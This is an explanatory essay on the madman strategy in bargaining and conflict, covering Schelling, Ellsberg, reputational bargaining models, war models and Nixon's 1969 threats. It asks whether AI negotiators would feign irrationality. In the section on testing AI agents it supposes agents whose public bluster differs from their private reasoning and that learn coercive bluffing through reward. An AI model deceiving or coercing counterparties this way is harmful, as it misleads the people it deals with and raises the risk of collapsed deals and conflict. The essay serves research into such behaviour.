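# Would AI negotiators and strategic advisers learn to feign irrationality?

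## Why appearing irrational can make a threat believable

Feigned irrationality means pretending to be unable or unwilling to weigh consequences in order to change what another party does. Its best-known form is the madman strategy, in which a leader or negotiator feigns irrationality to make others believe a threat that would ruin both sides if carried out. The name goes back to Richard Nixon, who tried in 1969 to seem uncontrollable to the governments in Hanoi and Moscow. The reasoning is older and comes from economists working on bargaining theory in the 1950s.

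Those economists had people and governments in mind. Today a person can also have a language model make and answer offers on their behalf (an AI negotiator) or ask one what to do next in a dispute (an AI adviser). These models learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of people who got their way by seeming dangerous. Their developers then trained most of them to be patient and reasonable, which prepares them poorly for feigning irrationality. It is therefore an open question whether AI agents adopt the tactic and gain from it, and whether AI advice makes a threat that relies on seeming irrational more or less believable to the other side.

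### Threats and the trouble with them

*Credible Commitments* defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit an opponent who complies. Both require a sacrifice from whoever carries them out, but a promise requires it when the opponent complies and a threat when the opponent doesn't. Someone who makes a threat therefore hopes never to carry it out, and the target knows this.

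The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence from what he called "compellence", a term he coined. Deterrence uses threats to stop an adversary from starting something, while compellence uses them to make an adversary do something. Deterrence can be passive, as when one side lays a minefield and waits for an intruder, who determines the timing. Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying forever, and the threatener often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target gives in. Schelling illustrated the difficulty with a film scene in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because the captive knows that he can't tell them anything if his throat is cut.

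A threat's credibility is the probability that its target assigns to the threatener carrying it out. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France, since doing so would invite a Soviet strike on America. Credibility is a problem whenever the punishment would hurt the threatener too, because by the time punishment is due, the threat has already failed and carrying it out gains nothing.

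Game theorists study this problem through the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash, which is far worse for both. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one driver; the other driver's are symmetric.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
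| This driver swerves | 0 | −10 |
| This driver goes straight | +10 | −100 |

A driver does better to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Each therefore wants the other to believe that he won't give way. Simply saying so convinces nobody, because a driver who finds that the other won't move would still rather swerve and lose 10 than crash and lose 100. A driver who looks too drunk to steer is convincing without saying anything, but he may only be pretending to be drunk, which would be feigned irrationality.

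### How much belief a threat needs

A target does not have to be convinced, only worried enough. Suppose that giving in to a demand costs the target 10, and that resisting costs nothing if the threat is empty and 100 if the threatener carries it out. If the threat's credibility is *p*, resisting costs the target 100*p* on average, which is less than 10 as long as *p* stays below 0.1. The critical risk, meaning the credibility above which the target does better by conceding than by resisting, is therefore 10%. When resisting an empty threat is free, as here, the critical risk is simply the cost of conceding divided by the cost of the punishment. (The chicken table gives the same threshold: a driver should swerve once the chance that the other will go straight passes 10%.)

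If the target is sure that a sane threatener would back down and a truly irrational one would not, the threat's credibility equals the threatener's reputation, which here is the probability the target assigns to the threatener being truly irrational. A target who is 88% sure that the irrationality is an act still sees a 12% chance that the threat will be carried out. If the punishment is terrible enough, that chance can make the target give in, so even fairly bad acting can work.

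The result changes, though, if the target thinks that even a real madman would carry out the threat only half the time. The same 12% suspicion then gives the threat a credibility of 6%, and the target resists. Raising the punishment from 100 to 1,000 lowers the critical risk to 1%, which seems to favour the most extravagant threats. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, accepted that a threat is too large only if its size makes it unbelievable. He wrote that threatening atomic destruction for a small misdemeanour would be merely superfluous unless the person under threat thought it too awful to be real and ignored it.

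The arithmetic also assumes that conceding makes the target safe. Someone who seems mad might punish a target that has already given in. If the chance of that is *q*, the target loses 10 plus 100*q* by conceding, and should concede only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than ten percentage points. A performance that raises *p* from 2% to 30% and leaves *q* at zero succeeds. If it also raises *q* to 25%, the gap is only five points and the target is better off resisting. Schelling argued in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only a listener who also believes that stopping will save him. Compellence makes this assurance harder to give, because the target has to believe that a threatener who has just won one concession won't demand another.

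The target must also be able to compare the payoffs of yielding and resisting. Schelling noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, so the madman strategy works only against a sane opponent. Two players who both adopt it are likely to end up with the −100 outcome in the table.

### Schelling's case for being less than rational

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers deals in which both sides prefer any price within some range to no deal. Each side would accept a worse price within that range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so logic alone can't determine the price, and the outcome depends on tactics. If one side makes itself unable to back down, and the other can see this, the other must either concede or get no deal.

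By 1960 Schelling had widened this into a claim about rationality itself, writing that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". He divided rationality into separate attributes, such as receiving messages, calculating correctly, holding consistent values, and controlling one's own acts and assets. In a conflict, an opponent can exploit each of these. An extortionist can make a person sign a cheque only if the person is able to sign one, so in principle the victim could escape by drugging himself or breaking the hand he signs with. Schelling found the same logic in the secret ballot, since nobody gains by threatening voters who cannot prove how they voted. He also included the rationality of "one's agents and partners" among the attributes of a person's rationality, so a person could give that up too. An AI negotiator is such an agent, and a user who wanted to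 look less than rational could leave that to the software.

Irrationality can protect a person from other people's threats, and it can also strengthen the person's own. Schelling illustrated the first effect with Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s. British and American diplomats tried to explain to him what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate, and apparently could not tell whether he understood. A threat cannot work if its target does not understand it, so the other side may not bother to make it.

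Schelling illustrated the offensive use of apparent irrationality with a stranger who comes to someone's porch and threatens to stab himself unless he is given $10. The stranger is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. In 1966 Schelling added a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists and walks past the London police with a bomb in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that he is safe because the police believe he would set off the bomb, and that without this belief the bomb wouldn't protect him.

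Schelling did not recommend that his own government feign irrationality. He observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that the truly vengeful probably find it easiest to feign a thirst for revenge. But he granted that displays can impress people. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, the tanks would burn and Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word in chorus. President Kennedy made a similar display in October 1962, when he promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba, although his defence secretary had set out a policy of controlled and flexible response less than six months earlier.

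But a government that has to look responsible most of the time can't look impetuous whenever that would be convenient. Schelling wanted the United States to rely on arrangements that left it no choice. His favourite was the garrison of 7,000 American troops in West Berlin. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but he wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there.

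### Ellsberg on blackmail and madness

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, also discussed threats in his public lectures on "The Art of Coercion" in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of the March 10 lecture, treats coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Threats are inherently implausible because punishing the victim harms the threatener too, and Ellsberg listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational in the situation, or appear irrational, or even, like Hitler, be irrational. Because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully explain.

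Another lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", covered Hitler's strategic use of perceived irrationality and what the same strategy would mean in the thermonuclear age, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *“Madman Theory” in War*. Ellsberg was wary of having people read the lectures as policy advice. When a newspaper reported that he had weighed the Berlin crisis in one of them, he replied in *To the Editors of the CRIMSON*, a letter to Harvard's student newspaper, that all six were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining. The History News Network records that he gave two lectures, on blackmail and on madness, to the Harvard seminar of Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser ten years later.

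### Four things people run together

Ellsberg's list separates several methods that popular accounts of the madman strategy confuse, and the difference matters a good deal when the actor is a machine. To the other party, a madman strategy can look the same as a commitment tactic, an ordinary bluff about facts or a display of emotion.

The madman strategy works by changing what the target believes about the threatener's mind. The target knows that carrying out the threat would be ruinous for both sides, but comes to suspect that the threatener doesn't know this or doesn't care.

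In a commitment tactic, a negotiator visibly removes or penalises their own option to back down, so they don't need to pretend. In Schelling's example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, including the lost bet, so his refusal is sincere, and the seller's best move is to accept $16,000. The seller can believe the refusal because a sensible buyer would walk away rather than pay more. The tactic fails if the seller can pay the third party to call off the bet.

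A house buyer who bluffs about facts might lie about his income or invent a rival house. The seller is misled only about what the buyer stands to lose, and still thinks the buyer weighs his losses correctly. Schelling identified a borderline case, in which a threatener pretends to hold the mistaken belief that carrying out the threat would do him little harm. This is closer to the madman strategy than to an ordinary bluff, because he is faking bad judgement.

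A display of emotion is part of a madman strategy only when it makes a ruinous threat more believable by suggesting that the speaker has stopped weighing the consequences. Anger can also be sincere and accurately show how much a person values the thing in dispute. A negotiator who pleads desperation is showing emotion too, but pleading does not make a ruinous threat more believable.

Real threats often combine anger, commitment and bluffing. Khrushchev was angry with Harriman, or seemed to be, and he also claimed a commitment by saying that the rockets would fly by themselves. He may have been bluffing about the rockets, since Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles able to reach Washington at the time.

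### Testing for it in an AI agent

Schelling warned that an observer can seldom be sure whether someone is using a tactic like this by calculation, intuition or accident. AI agents are in some ways easier to study than statesmen, because an experimenter can run the same dispute hundreds of times, change one sentence of the instructions, and often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Experiments such as those placing three language models in a simulated nuclear crisis can therefore help answer four questions.

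- Does the display differ from the agent's private assessment? An agent that reasons in private that retaliation would be a disaster, and then tells its opponent that it is indifferent to disaster, is feigning. If the private reasoning is as reckless as the public message, the agent may just be reasoning badly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model's account of its decision need not match what produced it.
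- Did the agent choose the display for its effect? A furious message may be no more than an imitation of how people write when they quarrel. Better evidence would be reasoning that names the reaction the agent hopes for, or a display that disappears when there is nobody to impress.
- Does the display survive a change of role brief? A role brief is the description of a character or position that an experimenter gives a model to play. A model that blusters after receiving the part of a volatile dictator has shown that it can act. Bluster from the same model in the part of a cautious accountant would be more telling.
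- Does it pay? The comparison has to include the deals that collapsed and the wars that started, as well as the concessions won. An agent could use the tactic constantly and lose by it.

These questions also help trace where the behaviour came from. Language models learn from text that includes Schelling's books, memoirs of the Nixon years, thrillers and negotiation guides, so a model might reproduce the madman strategy simply because it fits the scene. If so, models from different developers should feign irrationality without being asked to, whether or not it improves their results.

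A user or an experimenter can also tell an agent more directly to seem unhinged, in its role brief or in a persona prompt, which is an instruction to negotiate in a given manner. Behaviour that comes from instructions should stop when the instructions change. It is evidence of the agent's obedience and acting skill, but very weak evidence of what the agent would do without instructions.

The remaining route is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent even if the agent has no concept of madness. Schelling had heard that some inmates of mental hospitals got their way by threatening to cut their own veins, and he thought his small children understood the principle too, all without needing a theory of bargaining. An agent rewarded for extracting concessions might learn the same tactic by trial and error. The display should then grow during training and concentrate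 in the situations where it works. It might not look like madness to a human reader. An agent that repeats one demand forty times without explanation can put as much pressure on its opponent as one that rants, and economists have found this kind of stubbornness much easier to model than rage.

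## A bargaining model in which sane players imitate stubborn ones

Economists model feigned stubbornness by supposing that a few bargainers really are stubborn. These players, called obstinate types, make one demand and never accept less, whatever the delay costs. A sane player can make the same demand and refuse the same offers, and the opponent can't tell the two apart until one side concedes. Reputation in these models concerns obstinacy rather than madness, and is the probability that others assign to a player being the obstinate type.

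The approach began with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of would-be competitors, one town after another. The store might start a price war against the first to frighten off the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so a sane store won't fight there. The competitors can work this out, so fighting in the second-to-last town frightens nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this argument fails if competitors see even a small chance that the store will fight regardless of cost. A sane store then fights in the early towns so that later competitors still suspect it will always fight.

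Roger Myerson put such a type into a bargaining model in a 1991 textbook, where one player might insist on a fixed share. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allowed for the possibility that either player was stubborn. They presented their model as a counterpoint to Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982, in which two players known to be sane take turns making offers and agree at once on a split that depends on how impatient each is. Levin (2006), in lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, wrote that outcomes in the models that followed Rubinstein's depended a good deal on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. Abreu and Gul showed that these details stop mattering once both players might be stubborn and both can make offers frequently.

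### How holding out builds a reputation

Two players bargain over a prize worth 1. Player 1 demands a share *a*₁ and player 2 a share *a*₂, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Either player can concede at any time. If player 1 concedes, player 2 gets *a*₂ and player 1 gets the remaining 1 − *a*₂. The players discount the future at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, so a share is worth less to them the later they get it. If nobody ever concedes, both get nothing. Player 1 is obstinate with probability *z*₁ and player 2 with probability *z*₂.

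Both players are free to propose a compromise, but neither does, because the offer would prove that whoever made it is sane. Abreu and Gul, building on Myerson's argument, showed that a player who has proved this to a possibly obstinate opponent must accept the opponent's demand almost immediately, because a sane opponent does better by continuing to pretend to be obstinate. Offering a compromise therefore amounts to surrender, and the negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in.

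Suppose player 2 is sane and is deciding whether to concede now or a moment later. Conceding would give her 1 − *a*₁, so delay costs her *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) per unit of time. On the other hand, player 1 might concede first, which would give her *a*₂ instead, an improvement of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. If player 1 concedes at a rate of *λ*₁ per unit of time, she expects to gain *λ*₁(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) by waiting. In equilibrium the cost and the gain are equal, which gives

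*λ*₁ = *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

The same formula with the subscripts swapped gives player 2's rate. If player 1 conceded faster than his formula rate, player 2 would hold out, and if he conceded more slowly, she would give in immediately.

Only sane players concede, so players look more obstinate the longer they hold out. Player 1's reputation for obstinacy grows from *z*₁ to *z*₁e^(*λ*₁*t*) after time *t*, and reaches 1 at *T*₁ = −ln(*z*₁)/*λ*₁, by which time any sane player 1 would have conceded.

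Both reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. If player 1's got there earlier, a sane player 2 would have no reason to keep waiting and would concede immediately. Player 1 would expect this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate. So the player whose reputation would reach certainty later has to concede at the start with positive probability. If that player doesn't concede, their reputation jumps, which lets it catch up.

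### What a reputation is worth

Let both players demand 0.6 and discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a month. Conceding gives a player 0.4, and the demands exceed the prize by 0.2, so each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 a month. Now let player 1 be obstinate with probability 0.10 and player 2 with probability 0.01. His reputation would reach certainty after 11.5 months and hers after 23, so she has to catch up, and the probability that she concedes at once is 0.9. If she doesn't, her reputation jumps from 0.01 to 0.10, level with his. (The 0.9 averages over both kinds of player 2. The obstinate kind never concedes, so a sane player 2 concedes at once with a probability of about 0.91.)

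A sane player 1 therefore expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, nearly his full demand. Player 2 expects 0.40, which is what she gets by conceding.

If both reputations are 0.10, neither player has to catch up and neither concedes at the start. Each expects 0.40, so a fifth of the prize is lost. Nearly all of this loss comes from delay, because negotiations fail only when both players are obstinate, and the chance of that is 1%. Half of these negotiations last longer than about 1.7 months, and a few last most of a year. Obstinate players do slightly worse than sane ones, at about 0.39, because they keep holding out after any sane opponent would have given in.

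When both players concede at the same rate, the chance that player 2 gives in immediately is 1 − *z*₂/*z*₁, so only the ratio of their reputations matters. Two players with reputations of one in a million get 0.40 each, as do two players at 10%. But if both start at 1% and player 1 raises his reputation to 2%, player 2 concedes at once half the time and his payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.50. There is no fixed critical risk, because she compares his reputation with her own. An AI adviser that raised her estimate of him from 1% to 2% would be worth as much to him as a convincing performance.

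A player who demands more builds a reputation for obstinacy more slowly. Suppose both players start with a 10% reputation and player 1 demands 0.8 while player 2 still demands 0.6. He is offering her only 0.2, so she loses little by waiting, and he concedes at 0.05 a month while she concedes at 0.1. His refusals are weak evidence of obstinacy because even a sane player 1 would rarely have conceded so soon. He therefore has to concede at the start with a probability of 0.68, and he expects 0.40, no more than when he demanded 0.6. Her payoff rises to 0.47. Impatience also weakens a player. Abreu and Gul showed that a player who is vastly more patient than the opponent can imitate the greediest obstinate type and get that type's full demand from a sane opponent.

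They also let players choose among many stubborn demands to imitate. As truly stubborn players become rare on both sides at the same rate, delay disappears and the players share the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so equally patient players split it evenly. The loss of a fifth in the symmetric example persists when stubborn players are very rare only because the two sides are perfectly matched.

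Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, found a less fragile reason for delay. In their model a seller's production cost is either high or low, and the buyer doesn't know which. If the two costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough, the buyer opens with a price between them. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so he can credibly refuse it without a reputation for obstinacy, and he demands the entire surplus. A low-cost seller would copy him if that demand led to quick agreement, so in equilibrium the demand leads to agreement only after a delay, no matter how rare obstinate types are.

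### What the bluff depends on

A sane player can pass for obstinate only if the opponent thinks that some obstinate players exist. If player 1 is known to be sane and player 2 might not be, player 1 concedes at once, whatever he says. If both are known to be sane, they agree immediately, as in Rubinstein's model. Abreu and Gul also assume that both players know the discount rates and the starting probabilities, and that each knows the other knows them, whereas real negotiators usually have to guess these values.

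The obstinate type is also irrational in a predictable way. It accepts any offer that meets its demand and then demands nothing more, so a target that concedes is safe. A target would not be safe after conceding to the truly mad leader whom the economist Sandeep Baliga describes in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security*. The model therefore gives a reason to build a reputation for holding to one fixed demand, but not for being erratic.

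Abreu and Gul's players can only wait or concede, but other economists have studied what happens when a player can force a decision. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, an obstinate player may threaten to end negotiations permanently, and sane players can imitate this threat. Agreement becomes efficient, and bargaining power shifts to whoever can influence the deadline.

In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) let one player take the dispute to an outside authority such as a court. A player with a genuine case goes to court as soon as the evidence is ready, while a bluffer can go at any time and hope the other side settles. The option can hurt the player who has it. Each day without a filing makes the claim look weaker if opponents expect genuine claimants to file sooner than bluffers, and stronger if they expect the reverse. Someone feigning madness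 would face a similar difficulty once the opponent began to think a real madman would have acted by now.

People seem to imitate obstinacy when they have the chance. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the Abreu and Gul model in a laboratory experiment where some players were obstinate by design, and the human subjects mimicked them. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, noted that these subjects made more aggressive demands and held out longer than the theory predicts. They also cited eBay data showing that only about a third of negotiations in which buyers proposed their own price ended in immediate agreement. The eBay figures are consistent with many people being stubborn, though sellers could also be slow for ordinary reasons.

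### One reputation and two opponents

Everything so far concerns a single dispute, but Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a player who bargains with two opponents at once and is either obstinate with both or sane with both. Everyone sees every concession, so if this central player gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she is sane, and she then has to give in to the other as well.

The link changes the outcome only when one opponent has a stronger reputation than both of the other players. That opponent can wait at first, while the central player and the weaker opponent try to outlast each other. By waiting, the central player delays two settlements, but only the weaker opponent might concede to her in the meantime. If the two prizes are equal, the weaker opponent has to concede at twice the usual rate to keep her waiting, so his reputation grows twice as fast as hers. Unless her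 reputation starts well ahead of his, it falls behind, and she has to make up the difference by conceding to both opponents at the start with some probability.

With demands of 0.6, discount rates of 0.1 and two prizes worth 1 each, their formulas give these expected payoffs for sane players:

| Player | Starting reputation | Separate disputes | Linked disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central player (total from both) | 2% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
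| Stronger opponent | 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Weaker opponent | 1% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

If the disputes were separate, the central player would be the tougher party against the weaker opponent, who would concede to her immediately half the time. When the disputes are linked, he never concedes immediately, and there is a 37% chance that she immediately concedes to both opponents. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser proved that the link never helps the central player. Her loss from it doesn't fade as obstinacy becomes rare, provided that the ratios between the players' reputations stay the same, and a bigger prize in the other dispute can increase it. They suggest that a firm negotiating with two unions may therefore give surprisingly good terms to the smaller one.

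The central player can do even worse under other arrangements. If she faces her opponents one after the other, she may have to concede at the start even when all three players have equal reputations. The same is true if the second opponent sees that she has reached a deal elsewhere but can't see who gave in. An obstinate player is less likely to reach a deal, so any deal makes the second opponent doubt that she is obstinate.

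Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser don't discuss AI, so applying their result to AI negotiators is an inference. A language model that bargains for thousands of clients resembles a central player with thousands of opponents. Its readiness to give way comes largely from the same training whichever client it represents, so a concession made for one client is evidence of how it will behave for the rest. Opponents may not need to watch its other deals, since they can often rent the same model and bargain against it themselves. If a client wanted the model to feign obstinacy, the bluff's credibility would depend on how the model had behaved for other clients. The developer could make the bluff more believable by training every copy to hold out, but then every client would face the resulting delays.

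There is reason to doubt how far this holds, because a client's instructions might make the model obstinate in one negotiation and flexible in the next, leaving no shared type. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a little evidence on this. In the experiment, agents running on Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees and struck 186 deals. Some employees had asked for aggressive bargaining, but Anthropic found no significant effect of these instructions on whether items sold or, after adjusting for asking prices, on what they sold for. Employees whose agents ran on a stronger model did get better prices. Both results are what one would expect if the shared model matters more than each client's chosen posture, but this was a friendly office market where few people had much reason to hold out.

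The other doubt is whether opponents know which model they are facing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses reputation in markets where AI agents have no persistent identity, and separates an agent's average score from the amount of public evidence behind it. If nobody can connect an agent to its earlier deals, past concessions don't hurt its reputation and past refusals don't help it, so the agent has to build its reputation within a single negotiation.

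### When holding out means war

In Abreu and Gul's model, a bluff mostly causes delay. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) applies the same idea to disputes between countries, where a bluff can lead to war. Its "crazy" leader always picks the more aggressive of two actions. In the simplest version, a challenger chooses between peace and attack. The target of an attack can surrender or retaliate, and if it retaliates, the challenger chooses between an armistice and total war. The payoffs below are for a target that is slightly better off fighting to an armistice than surrendering.

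| Outcome | Challenger | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| Attack, then surrender | 3 | 1 |
| Attack, retaliation, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Attack, retaliation, total war | 0 | 0 |

If both leaders are known to be sane, the target would retaliate against an attack, because it knows the challenger would then prefer an armistice to total war. The challenger would get a payoff of 1.9, less than it gets from peace, so it doesn't attack.

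Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the challenger is crazy. The target does better to surrender only if the chance that its attacker is crazy is above 9.1%, its critical risk. If sane challengers never attacked, any attack would prove that the challenger was crazy and the target would surrender, so a sane challenger would want to attack too. If sane challengers always attacked, the target would still think an attacker 99% likely to be sane, and would retaliate. In equilibrium, a sane challenger attacks about 10% of the time. At that rate, an attack raises the target's estimate of the chance that the challenger is crazy from 1% to 9.1%, and the target retaliates 91% of the time.

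War therefore breaks out with a probability of about 10%, ten times the probability that the challenger is crazy, and over 90% of the wars are between two sane leaders. The sane challenger gains nothing on average by attacking, because an attack brings surrender 9% of the time and an armistice otherwise, for an average payoff of 2, the same as peace.

Abreu and Gul's model differs from Acharya and Grillo's war model on who gains from a reputation for irrationality. In Abreu and Gul's model, raising the suspicion that a player is stubborn from 1% to 2%, against an opponent at 1%, increases his payoff from 0.40 to 0.50. In the war model, raising the suspicion that the challenger is crazy from 1% to 2% makes sane challengers attack twice as often and doubles the risk of war to about 20%, but their payoff stays at 2. The results differ because Abreu and Gul's players have already made incompatible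 demands, so a better reputation simply makes the other side give in sooner. Acharya and Grillo's challenger can still choose peace. As long as attacking looks better than peace, sane challengers attack more often, which makes an attack less convincing as a sign of craziness, until attacking is no better than peace.

The madman strategy does work in their model if the target's initial suspicion that the challenger is crazy is strong enough. When that suspicion is above 9.1% in this example, the target surrenders to any attack, so every sane challenger attacks and gets 3. The payoff to a reputation for craziness is therefore flat up to that threshold and then jumps, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it rises smoothly as soon as a player pulls ahead of the opponent.

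In Acharya and Grillo's full model, the target may also be crazy, and it makes an offer after an attack. The reputation motive, as they call it, limits how often a sane leader can feign craziness, because the rarer real craziness is, the less often a sane leader can imitate it convincingly. The opposing defence motive pushes a sane target to feign craziness more often. If the challenger comes to think the target is less likely to be crazy, the target has to make generous offers less often, or sane challengers would always attack. When both leaders are very probably sane, both sometimes feign craziness and the challenger does no better than under peace. When the target is likely enough to be crazy, a sane challenger never attacks.

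Imitating a madman also works only if the target would accept the madman's demand. Acharya and Grillo assume that a crazy challenger's demand, though high, still leaves the target better off than an armistice would. Otherwise the target would never accept it, and a sane challenger would gain nothing by making the same demand. Schelling described the same limit for threats, which can be too awful to be believed, but here it applies to the demand.

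Both models assume the opponent already suspects that the player might be mad. They show how a sane player can exploit this suspicion when the opponent puts the chance of madness at 1% or 10%, but a leader whom everyone considers calculating would first have to create the suspicion.

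## Nixon's attempt to seem uncontrollable in 1969

Richard Nixon thought his opponents already suspected him of being dangerous. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in a 1978 memoir that Nixon told him in the summer of 1968, while running for president, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. Nixon's aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that "we can't restrain him when he's angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. *The "Madman Theory" Was Quintessential Nixon*, a historian's article for History News Network, adds that Nixon expected the communists to believe any threat of force he made "because it's Nixon".

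Haldeman is not an ideal witness, since he had gone to prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. According to OB Rag's *In 1969 President Nixon Threatened to Use Nuclear Weapons in Vietnam* (2022), Nixon told an interviewer in 1984 that he had never used the term "madman theory" and had rarely discussed the substance of foreign policy with Haldeman. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also described the president's strategy, in a 1972 conversation with a Pentagon official. He said Nixon would "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'", according to a record obtained by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

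Nixon had probably learned the approach as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower believed he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. When State Department staff looked into this in 1965, they found no record of a warning that specific. The National Security Archive doubts that Eisenhower's hints did much to end the war, so Nixon may have been copying a tactic that had not worked.

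The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball define the madman theory as threatening force so excessive that an adversary might think the threatener crazy. *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory* (Krepon, 2015), a review of their book, quotes this definition. It is broader than feigned irrationality, because a threat can be excessive and still sound deliberate, as most of Nixon's threats in 1969 did.

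### Hints, a feint and a deadline

A week after his inauguration, Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with Kissinger, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed military actions that might "jar" the North Vietnamese into concessions at the Paris peace talks. Military planners responded with a list of real or pretended operations. One was a "technical escalation", in which experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would visit the Far East while diplomats hinted at new weapons. Laird forwarded the list but wrote that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than its prospects. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) recounts that Kissinger asked for something with a "lower profile". A White House strategy paper from March, probably by Kissinger's aide Morton Halperin, proposed making the Soviets worry that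 "we are losing our patience and may get out of control".

For the first display, the White House approved a plan in April to make Hanoi think that the United States was about to mine Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The Navy sent 1,000 mines to the Philippines, where carrier pilots practised laying them. The National Security Archive concludes that this failed to intimidate North Vietnam. But the mines alarmed two US Senate investigators, who learned of them in August and remembered that Nixon had talked during his campaign about mining Haiphong.

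Nixon and Kissinger also made threats in person. On 14 May Nixon told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that if Hanoi remained unresponsive he could convince Americans of the need for "other measures". Kissinger repeated the hint on 11 June. Dobrynin's account of the June meeting, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (1969), went to the Politburo in July and is the best evidence of how anyone on the receiving end understood these threats. In it he called them "attempts to blackmail" the Vietnamese and, in part, the Soviet Union, but added that Moscow could not entirely rule out military action and had to be ready for it. Dobrynin therefore gave the threats some credibility, but he thought Nixon would act if he judged that the situation justified it, as a calculating opponent would.

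On 15 July Nixon gave a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, a spoken warning to pass on to the leaders in Hanoi. If the Paris talks had produced no solution by 1 November, Nixon would "regretfully" turn to "measures of great consequence and force". In early August he told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, that he didn't make idle threats. A rumour that Nixon was considering nuclear weapons was going around in Saigon. Kimball and Burr (2018) discuss a CIA report that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, told a political meeting in July that Nixon was getting advice to use a nuclear weapon against the North. They don't know who told Thieu this.

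On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger, by arrangement, while Dobrynin was in Kissinger's office. Kissinger then told the ambassador that the train had left the station. According to the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant*, Kissinger afterwards told Nixon that Hanoi must be taking the threats seriously, because it had told Moscow about his secret meeting with North Vietnamese diplomats in August. This was weak evidence, since Dobrynin said Hanoi had called that meeting its best conversation so far and thought something might come of it, which doesn't suggest fear.

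### The secret alert

A real plan, known as DUCK HOOK, lay behind the deadline. It began in July as a plan to mine Haiphong and grew to include bombing. A September draft also contained two nuclear options, against mountain passes into Laos and railway lines to China. Anthony Lake, another Kissinger aide, asked what the United States would do if the attacks failed. Laird warned that under a similar plan by the military, the United States could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and would interrupt North Vietnam's supplies only temporarily. Nixon also feared "horrible results" if he attacked between the antiwar demonstrations due on 15 October and in mid-November.

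In October, Nixon called off the attack that was supposed to follow the deadline and ordered a secret alert of American nuclear forces instead. He therefore sent his most dramatic signal after he had already decided not to attack.

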